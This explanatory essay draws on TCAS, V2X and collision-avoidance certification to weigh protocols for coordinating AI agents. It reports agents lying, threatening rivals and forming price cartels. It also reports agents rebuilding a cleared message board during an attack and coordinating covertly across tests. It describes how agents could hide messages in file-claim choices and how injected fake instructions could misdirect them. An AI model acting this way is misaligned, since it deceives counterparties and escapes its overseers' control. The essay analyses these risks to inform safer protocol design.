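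Language-model agents may be prone to the same mistake, because they can usually think of a plausible argument that a rule doesn't apply. They also overlook messages, as the coding agents in the ParallACT benchmark did with about a third of theirs. But while TCAS usually relies on a pilot to follow its instructions, a code repository can reject an edit to a file that another agent has claimed. An agent that misunderstands the rule then loses some time but doesn't damage anyone's work.

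### When does it pay to break a give-way rule?

Suppose that an agent gains $g$ by going first when the other agent backs down, and loses $L$ if neither does and their actions collide. If the other backs down with probability $q$, breaking the rule is better on average than yielding when

$$qg>(1-q)L.$$

For instance, two agents might want the same hour on a testing machine. Going first is worth 10 dollars to either principal, and a collision costs each 40 dollars. If the agent with priority backs down 95% of the time, the other agent gains an average of $0.95\times10-0.05\times40=7.50$ dollars by ignoring the rule. Players face the same temptation in the game of chicken.

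Making the offender pay for collisions has a limited effect because the victim usually backs down, leaving no collision to pay for. In this example, if the offender's principal also had to pay for the other side's 40 dollars in damage, the average gain would fall only to 5.50 dollars. Liability would remove the gain only if the damage to the other side were at least 150 dollars. It should therefore work better for serious harm, such as a lost database, than for everyday queue-jumping.

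Penalizing agents for breaking the rule, whether or not a collision follows, is more effective, but somebody has to detect the violation. In the simulated town where agents could report crimes, they reported only about a third of them. If violations were detected at that rate, the penalty would have to exceed $22.50 to outweigh a gain of $7.50.

*Exclusion* means barring offenders from the shared resource, which costs them the benefit of future cooperation. If taking part is worth 2 dollars per encounter, and after each one there is a probability $p$ of another, the agent can expect future encounters worth

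$$\frac{2p}{1-p}.$$

If others always catch the offender, this exceeds 7.50 when $p$ is above about 79%. An agent that exists for a single task has no future encounters to lose. Anthropic writes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". The record would therefore have to belong to the principal, who will probably start more agents. Creating a new identity would also have to cost more than the principal gains from cheating.

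Training also affects how agents respond to these incentives. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude agents lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When it removed that training from Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. This is encouraging because it means developers can reduce such behavior. But each developer controls only its own models, and a company whose agents always yield may lose customers to one whose agents don't.

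Taking turns would also reduce the temptation, since an agent that gave up its hour on the testing machine would have priority for the next one.

### False messages

The rule adopted after Überlingen requires crews to obey an advisory without checking it, which makes a false advisory more dangerous. TCAS uses radio standards that don't authenticate the sender, and its designers did not build it to withstand attacks, according to the survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025).

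Researchers have shown that false radio signals could make TCAS react to an aircraft that isn't there. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (2020) found that, under some conditions, this could make an aircraft with TCAS more likely to collide than one without it. Even without a collision, repeated false alerts could lead a crew to divert or switch TCAS off, according to *Safety vs. Security* (2019). False advisories would also make it harder for controllers to manage the surrounding traffic, because they are not allowed to interfere with an advisory, according to *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016). That study also found an unusually wide gap between how secure aviation professionals believed TCAS to be and how secure it was.

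The question still arises with ACAS X, the newer system. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) examines attacks on it and notes that there had been very little research on the security of collision avoidance.

Cars that use V2X do sign their messages, but an approved car can still report a false position. Researchers therefore develop *misbehavior detection*, which looks for messages that can't be true. They often test it on VeReMi, a public collection of simulated messages with labels that identify the false ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses several types from this collection:

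- The car always reports the same position.
- It shifts its true position by a fixed amount.
- It reports random positions or speeds.
- It sends correct information too late.

Some faulty messages are much easier to detect than others. If a car reports a speed of 20 meters per second but keeps reporting the same position, a receiver can detect the error from the messages alone. If the car shifts every reported position by 30 meters, its messages are consistent with each other, so the receiver needs a camera, radar or another car's report to discover the error. A message that was correct when sent but arrives a second late places a car moving at 20 meters per second 20 meters behind its true position.

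A receiving car can run such checks itself and report suspicious senders to an authority, but it may brake before it detects that a message is false. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that earlier test systems measured detection and reporting but not how the vehicles moved. It records the vehicles' movements as well.

Any web page, file or message that an AI agent reads could contain a fake urgent protocol instruction, the equivalent of a false radio signal. An agent that puts such instructions ahead of its principal's would be easy to stop or misdirect. Protocol messages should therefore arrive through a separate channel, and a program should check their signatures before they reach the model. The central register needs checking too, as the cheating host in the simulated town showed.

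### Would an agent notice a lie?

Software agents can check some of each other's claims directly. If an agent announces that it has finished with a file, the repository's history will show whether the agent has saved its changes. Claims about things only the sender can see, such as how urgent its task is, are harder to check, so the receiver has to judge how far to trust the sender.

Anthropic tested this in 2026 with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of several routes to take. The agent couldn't observe the routes itself, so it relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

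In the routing task, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as the scout lied more often, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal listener that knew which reports were false. Evidently, newer models can learn to discount an unreliable source even without a warning.

The test was fairly easy for the listener, however, because three of the four scouts were honest and the liar didn't adapt. A real adversary could tell the truth until an important decision came up, or lie only about things that nobody else could see. It could also start several agents that all supported the same lie, which would make the honest scout look unreliable.

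Making agents more suspicious would cause a different problem. In Anthropic's group decisions about job candidates, the agents had to believe a lone dissenter to choose correctly, so an agent that dismissed every report others couldn't confirm would do worse. Anthropic argues that human institutions handle the problem by changing speakers' incentives. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness.

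A protocol could let an agent accept another agent's claim that its repair is urgent, but require the claiming agent's principal to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an audit found the claim false. This would discourage lies without requiring the receiving agent to detect them. The deposit works only for claims that someone can check later, and the auditor would need access to information that the principal may want to keep private.

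### Can a safety channel become a cartel?

Agents that are good at coordinating can also coordinate against everyone else. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game in which they all sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price for it, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In theory, sellers in this game undercut each other until the selling price is close to the wholesale price.

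When the agents had a private channel, one warned the others in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

A public list of prices can be enough to deter sellers from undercutting each other. Suppose three sellers buy at 10 dollars, sell at 15 and share 90 customers equally, so each earns $30\times5=150$ dollars a round. If one cuts its price to 14 and gets all the customers, it earns 360 dollars that round, 210 more than before. But the others see the cut and match it, after which each earns only 120 dollars a round. The first seller now earns 30 dollars less per round than before the cut, so its gain is gone after seven rounds. If the others cut to 10 instead, the gain is gone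 within two rounds.

Agents that meet repeatedly and can see what the others did can maintain a high price. Exclusion discourages agents from breaking a give-way rule under the same conditions. A public record of every agent's actions would help honest participants catch cheats, but it would also help a cartel catch members who lower their prices. One remedy is to show the full record to an auditor and give each agent only the entries it needs to avoid a conflict. The drone companies' discovery service already works somewhat like this, because a company requests details only of flights near its own.

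The pricing experiment doesn't show how often agents would collude in a real market. All the sellers had the same costs and the same goal, and Anthropic connects the result to agents' tendency to behave alike. Agents from different companies, with different costs, might find it harder to settle on a price.

Agents have also coordinated without permission outside such games. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI unknowingly cleared the original. Anderson also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across tests. A protocol for coding agents would operate in a shared repository, so the repository's owner would have to monitor it for unauthorized coordination.

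### Would a smaller vocabulary help?

TCAS units exchange only two prohibitions, so airlines can't use these messages to discuss fares. Katz and colleagues describe a similar pair for turns, "do not turn left" and "do not turn right". AI agents could also use a short list of fixed messages, such as "I am editing this function" or "do not change this table before 14:00".

Limiting agents to a fixed list of messages would make open conspiracy harder and monitoring easier, because a program could reject anything not on the list. Agents could still communicate secretly through the choices they make. An agent that can claim any one of 1,024 files conveys 10 bits by its choice, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A hundred unnecessary claims could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence of about 125 characters. The agents would first need a shared code, and experiments with small cooperative games suggest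 that they often fail to find one without talking. But copies of one model might sometimes succeed, and agents that could talk elsewhere could agree on a code there.

A small vocabulary can't prevent collusion that needs no messages, as the penny-matching showed. Anthropic compared free conversation with no direct communication, so its results don't show how much difference a small vocabulary would make.

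Limiting agents to fixed messages could make legitimate coordination much harder. A fixed message can identify a function, but it can't easily explain that one developer wants stricter variable names while another wants to allow dots in them. In the ParallACT benchmark, parallel Opus 4.8 agents did much better on such pairs of requests when each had the other's full request. A vocabulary small enough to prevent agents from discussing prices would probably also prevent them from sharing their requests.

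How freely agents should be allowed to talk depends on whether they work for the same company. Agents within one company can usually talk freely, since the company is entitled to coordinate its own work. Rivals' agents could use fixed messages for routine matters such as claiming a file, and switch to ordinary language on a recorded channel when fixed messages aren't enough. A company could also keep pricing information away from the agents that talk to its rivals, so they would have little to collude about. This is practical for an agent that repairs shared code, but not for one that buys and sells, since a trading agent needs to know the price.

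## How would a protocol for AI agents be tested, and who could make it binding?

Before regulators accepted ACAS Xa for airliners, its designers tested it in simulated encounters modeled on nine months of American radar tracks. They also staged 279 encounters with real aircraft and flew the system in ordinary traffic around the United States for another nine months. None of the agent protocols described so far has been tested on this scale.

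### Where do the test cases come from?

Jets collide only about once in nine years, too rarely for engineers to test a collision-avoidance system in airline service. They instead generate realistic test cases with an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other.

Katz and colleagues describe how to build one. Engineers search radar tracks for aircraft that came close together and record quantities such as height and speed. They then fit two *Bayesian networks*, which describe how the probability of each quantity depends on the others. The first network covers how encounters begin, including the fact that aircraft at greater heights tend to fly faster. The second covers how an encounter develops from one moment to the next. If $x_0$ is the starting situation and $x_t$ is the situation after $t$ steps, the probability of a whole encounter is

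$$P(x_0,\dots,x_T)=P(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t).$$

To create a test case, a computer draws a starting situation from the first network and lets the second move the aircraft.

When a controller is in touch with both aircraft, an instruction to one can depend on what the other is doing, so the model has to generate the two tracks together. If both pilots are flying by sight, it can generate each track separately. For new types of aircraft, there may be no tracks to learn from, in which case engineers have to rely on experts' estimates.

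Near collisions are rare even in simulation. If the chance of one is one in a billion, a billion simulated encounters will contain only one on average. An estimate accurate to within about 10% needs around a hundred, and therefore 100 billion encounters. *Importance sampling* reduces the work by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and counting each for less. If situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real traffic and the computer generates it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate from $n$ encounters is

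$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ ends in a near collision}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose that one in 10,000 real encounters is a head-on approach at the same height, but half of the simulated encounters are. Each simulated head-on approach then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. If 50 of 1,000 simulated encounters are head-on approaches that end in a near collision, they add $50\times0.0002/1{,}000$ to the estimated rate, or one near collision per 100,000 real encounters.

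Engineers also search for failures directly. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls the chance events in a simulation, such as the other aircraft's movements, and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a near collision. Collision avoidance was one of its first uses, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars and language models.

### What did formal proof find?

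A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including dangerous ones that simulation can miss. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities, worked out when following an ACAS X advisory is certain to prevent a near mid-air collision. They assumed that the other aircraft holds its course and vertical speed.

The researchers proved general conditions under which an advisory is safe. Their computer-checked proof covers continuous motion, including the moments between time steps. In a simple case, two aircraft are in level flight, one 50 feet below the other, and ACAS X advises the upper one to climb. Its crew take five seconds to react, then accelerate upward at 8 ft/s² until they are climbing at 25 ft/s. They have to gain 50 feet to be 100 feet above the other aircraft, which takes about another 3.6 seconds.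 The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are at least 8.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally.

Comparing the conditions with a version of the ACAS X table then in development revealed counterexamples in which a crew could follow the advisory exactly and still have a near collision with an aircraft that did nothing unexpected.

A counterexample doesn't mean that a collision is likely. The situation might almost never occur, or a later advisory might still prevent the collision. The team later analyzed that second possibility as a separate, weaker condition. Sometimes no maneuver would help. But the proof gave the designers specific situations to examine, including some that random sampling might never have produced.

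The ACAS X tables are large, so researchers have compressed them into neural networks, a step that could introduce errors. Verification software can check for these errors, for instance by showing that a network always advises climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below.

### From flight test to certificate

Staged flights can't demonstrate that a system is safe. Even if all 279 had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been about 1%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after $n$ trials without a failure is roughly $3/n$. The flights were mainly meant to check the simulations against reality and find out what pilots thought of the alerts. They also revealed several performance problems, and the nine months of ordinary flying led to changes in the traffic alerts and tracking software.

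A tested design becomes binding in several steps. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions agree on a performance standard, which for ACAS X includes the decision logic as computer code. Regulators then tell manufacturers how to build equipment that meets the standard, approve its installation on each type of aircraft, and set procedures for pilots and controllers. Once in service, the equipment broadcasts a report whenever it issues an advisory, so researchers can look for problems that testing missed.

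### What would an encounter model for agents need?

Testing a protocol for AI agents would require records of real encounters between agents. Public pull requests are a start, and Subramanian and colleagues used them to estimate how often agents' changes conflict. But they leave out most abandoned work and private messages, as well as what each principal asked for. Radar tracks aircraft without their owners' cooperation, whereas the companies that run agents and shared platforms can keep their logs private. They may have good reasons to, since the logs contain customers' business. A platform could instead publish a model fitted to its logs without releasing the logs, much as many aviation encounter models are public.

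The distinction between linked and separate tracks would also need rethinking. Two agents with no common controller may still behave alike because they are copies of one AI model, as when 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name. A statistical model that drew their actions independently would badly underestimate how often they clash.

Engineers would then have to define a near miss. A near mid-air collision is easy to detect because it depends only on distance. Fewer than one in ten is an actual collision, so near misses provide more data than accidents do. For agents, one candidate is a *stale write*, in which an agent tries to change something that another agent has changed since the first agent last read it. Databases and repositories can already detect stale writes with version numbers.

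Counting stale writes would miss the pricing example from Xia and colleagues, where one agent's new function made another agent's stored prices wrong even though the two agents changed different code. Catching such cases requires a second definition of a near miss, such as two changes that pass their tests separately but fail together. Nobody knows how often either kind of near miss leads to damage, and the rate surely differs between a documentation file and a payment system.

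Model updates make it hard to keep test results current. A TCAS unit behaves the same way until someone changes its software, but AI companies replace their models much more often than airlines replace TCAS. Ten models form 55 possible pairs, counting each model paired with itself, and an update to one model means retesting ten of them. Ten models also form 220 possible groups of three, again allowing repeats, and an update to one model means retesting 55 of them.

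Designers can reduce this burden by keeping the most important checks outside the model. If a repository rejects every stale write, a model update can't make agents overwrite each other's work, though it could make them waste more time. Retesting would then mostly measure how much useful work the agents get done.

Current benchmarks resemble staged flights more than encounter models. CooperBench, ParallACT and Anthropic's migration experiment mostly put copies of one model together on tasks chosen because they interact. Hayler and colleagues paired a Gemini model with a GPT model, but in games far simpler than real work. These tests measure how agents handle a difficult meeting but not how often one occurs, and both matter. If 1% of meetings involved contradictory requests and 80% of those went wrong, while 2% of all other meetings went wrong, then 10,000 meetings would produce 80 failures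 from contradictory requests and 198 ordinary failures. A developer who tested only the contradictory requests would miss most of the failures.

A protocol could also be tested in ordinary use, as collision-avoidance systems were on ordinary flights. A repository's maintainers could run it for some months without enforcing it, record what it would have blocked, and compare this with what went wrong.

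### Why did TCAS become mandatory when car radios did not?

Good test results don't compel anyone to adopt a system. TCAS became compulsory after two accidents in which an airliner hit a small private plane. The San Diego collision of September 1978 killed 144 people, and the Cerritos collision of August 1986 killed 82. In December 1987, Congress required airliners with more than 30 seats to carry TCAS by the end of 1991, and later extended the deadline to the end of 1993.

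TCAS couldn't have advised the crew at Cerritos to climb or descend, because the small plane's transponder didn't report its altitude. Regulators therefore also required private planes near the busiest American airports to carry altitude-reporting transponders from 1989, so TCAS depended on thousands of private owners as well as the airlines that paid for it.

V2X had an early advantage because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages American civilian radio frequencies, set aside 75 megahertz for road safety in 1999. In January 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed that every new car carry a V2X radio, at an estimated cost of $135 to $301 per car.

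By then, carmakers were dividing between two incompatible kinds of radio. The proposal was based on DSRC, which is related to Wi-Fi, while C-V2X came from the mobile-phone industry. Few cars were using the frequencies, and companies that wanted more room for Wi-Fi argued that the frequencies were being wasted. In November 2020, the FCC gave 45 of the 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses and reserved the other 30 for C-V2X. NHTSA formally withdrew its proposal in November 2023. The FCC completed its rules for C-V2X in November 2024, but they don't require carmakers to install it.

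Several differences help explain the two outcomes:

- **Network effects.** Unlike TCAS, V2X radios offered early buyers little until other cars had them too. Automatic emergency braking, which relies on a car's own sensors, helped its first buyers immediately.
- **Rival standards.** The FAA had settled on one design for TCAS and had authority over both the equipment and the airspace. NHTSA could require a radio in every car, but a different agency controlled the frequencies, and the industry disagreed about which radio to use.
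- **Who pays.** TCAS was a small part of the cost of an airliner, and passengers shared it. A V2X mandate would have added a visible charge to every new car, much of it for the benefit of other drivers.
- **Public pressure.** Each airliner collision killed many people at once. Far more people die on American roads, but in thousands of separate crashes.

Most proposals for coordinating agents look more like V2X on these points. Announcing an agent's plans helps only if other agents read the announcements, and the agent's principal pays for the extra tokens. In ParallACT, for instance, exchanging messages and requests more than doubled the cost of parallel work on contradictory tasks.

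### What do today's agent protocols settle?

Of the two most widely supported agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give another a task. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has overseen both since August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support A2A.

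The current version of MCP dates from July 28, 2026. According to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now stands alone, so a server no longer has to remember an earlier conversation with the agent. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* describes an optional extension for long-running tasks that lets the agent's software cancel them. MCP has no rule for two agents that call the same tool with incompatible aims.

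A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), an agent publishes a "card" listing its skills and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a task, which then moves through fixed states such as working, waiting for input, completed or rejected. The sender can cancel the task before it ends, but cancellation doesn't help with a stranger's agent that is working for someone else.

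*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) argues that MCP and A2A both assume a single principal who owns and trusts every agent. That is too strong for A2A, since its supporters designed it to connect agents from different companies, and the receiving agent can refuse a task. A2A is better described as a protocol for delegating tasks. It works when one agent wants another's help, but gives no guidance when two agents want to edit the same file and neither is working for the other.

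Other surveys found similar gaps. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols and found that none supports voting or keeps a record of dissent. *AI Agent Internet Architecture* (Park and Siddique, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, lists eight functions that agents need, including discovery, authorization and a way to revoke permission. The list doesn't include settling conflicts over shared resources. The draft asks how to revoke an agent's permission mid-task without leaving the work half done, but has no answer yet.

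Identity and payment protocols also deal with permission. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a way for websites to authenticate automated visitors. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" to show that a user approved a purchase. If two agents with valid identities and permission both try to buy the last ticket, neither protocol determines which should get it.

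### Proposals that do cover disputes

A few less established designs go further. OpenIntent proposes that only the agent holding the lease on a resource can change it, and that agents in conflict can ask a person to decide.

MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues propose, covers more of a dispute. It works as follows:

1. An agent announces its goal, the resources it will touch, a priority and an expiry time.
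2. A coordinating program compares this with other agents' announcements and reports any conflict to those involved.
3. The agents' owners, or an arbiter chosen in advance, settle the conflict.
4. If nobody settles it in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resource, so that no agent can change it until someone decides.

| Protocol | Who goes first? | Claims on a resource | Halting a dispute |
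|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 version | No rule | None | An agent's software can cancel its own task |
| A2A 1.0 | No rule | None | An agent can cancel a task it gave |
| OpenIntent's leasing rule | Whoever holds the lease | Leases that expire | An administrator can revoke a lease |
| MPAC | Owners or an arbiter decide | Announced plans that expire | Freezes the disputed resource |

Freezing is the closest of these to a right to halt a dispute, but an agent could abuse it. By announcing plans that overlap with a rival's and rejecting every compromise, it might keep the rival's work frozen until the arbiter responded. A fallback rule that picked a temporary winner at random would reduce the incentive to do this.

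Qian and colleagues tested MPAC with three Claude agents reviewing connected parts of a program. The job took 27 seconds with MPAC, compared with 132 seconds when a person coordinated the agents and they worked one at a time. The agents' total thinking time hardly changed, at 63 seconds without MPAC and 57 with it, so the gain came from removing the waiting and letting the agents work simultaneously. Because the agents in the comparison took turns, the test doesn't show how many collisions MPAC prevents among agents that would otherwise work in parallel.

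Telephone networks already have formal rules for this kind of problem. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) describes standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, for automated programs that manage a network. The standards let operators give each program a priority, disable particular actions, and control which programs may act at the same time.

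These tools work best on conflicts that someone can spot in advance, such as one program requesting a data rate below 5 megabits per second for a cell and another requesting one above 8. A conflict is harder to spot when one program tilts an antenna to improve coverage and another saves power in a way that cancels the improvement, because the two requests don't directly contradict each other. Janz and colleagues suggest trying the combined actions on a simulated copy of the network first. Their paper is an individual draft with no official standing, and it expires on December 12, 2026, unless they renew it.

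### Who could make a rule binding?

Owners of shared resources have the most direct power to enforce a protocol. A code-hosting service, database provider or marketplace can refuse any action that breaks its rules, so it doesn't need to find and punish offenders afterward. The new version of MCP makes this slightly easier by putting the tool's name in each request's header, where a gateway can check it without reading the body. But the header might show only that an agent is calling an "update record" tool, so a gateway would still have to read the body to enforce a claim on one customer's record.

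Platforms can also set rules that serve themselves, such as giving their own agents priority. They can enforce rules only on their own sites, so an agent that books a flight on one site and a hotel on another might face a different rule on each, with nobody responsible for the combination.

Standards bodies could make the rules consistent, but they rarely have the power to enforce them. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an IETF group that is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but isn't trying to enforce compliance. In aviation, committees' performance standards become binding when regulators adopt them. Platforms or customers' contracts could make a protocol binding on AI agents.

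The groups would also have to agree with each other. Flanagan finds less duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the W3C, the main standards body for the web. Park and Siddique are more worried, because individual IETF drafts already use different models of identity and delegation. They want a common vocabulary before overlapping designs come into wide use.

Governments could require a protocol, but so far they have mostly encouraged standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, another agency or a contract requires them.

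The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider when assessing serious risks. This could encourage the kind of testing described above. However, the code applies to the companies that develop models and has no rule for which of two agents should yield.

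Insurers could encourage companies to follow a protocol through lower premiums rather than prohibitions. If following it cut a company's expected claims from $2,000 a year to $500, an insurer could offer a discount of up to $1,500. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, already links insurance for AI agents to an audit standard, AIUC-1. But insurers need loss records to set such discounts, and hardly any exist yet for collisions between agents. A company also has little reason to insure against damage to strangers if nobody can trace that damage to its agent, so liability law and reliable identifiers would have to come first.

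### Is it too early to fix the rules?

V2X shows the risk of choosing a standard too soon. Regulators built their plans around one radio technology, and a rival arrived before most cars had the first. Agent protocols are changing even faster. Ghumare, who wrote an early guide to A2A, says that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong in its technical details, and MCP has dropped or begun to retire several of its original features. Models are changing too, so a rule written for agents that usually fought over a server might be needlessly strict for a model like Mythos 5, which nearly always made peace.

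Waiting is also risky. Once companies have built products around incompatible rules, each has a reason to resist the others' version. In aviation, TCAS became compulsory only after two disasters, and AI agents could likewise do serious damage before anyone agreed on a remedy.

Research programs can produce evidence in the meantime. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has a £50 million program called Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents coordinate and negotiate securely on people's behalf. It includes an arena where teams can test agents against adversaries. This would produce encounters between agents built by different people, which current benchmarks mostly lack. But because contestants would be trying to break each other's agents, the arena would be closer to a stress test than to ordinary use, and its results would still need to be combined with logs from real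 use.

Standards bodies could also limit their standards to what every agent must share, such as the format of a claim, what counts as a near miss, and how to ask for a pause. Companies could then keep improving how their agents decide what to claim and when to give way. TCAS and ACAS X coordinate using the same short messages, although their decision methods are very different.

Even a small shared rule will need revision, and old and new versions will then be in use at the same time. MCP's policy now requires at least twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it. For most features this overlap is only an inconvenience, but two versions of a priority rule could give priority to different agents. A2A rejects a request when the two sides have no version in common, and a shared resource could likewise reject changes from either agent until both use the same version of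 the rule.
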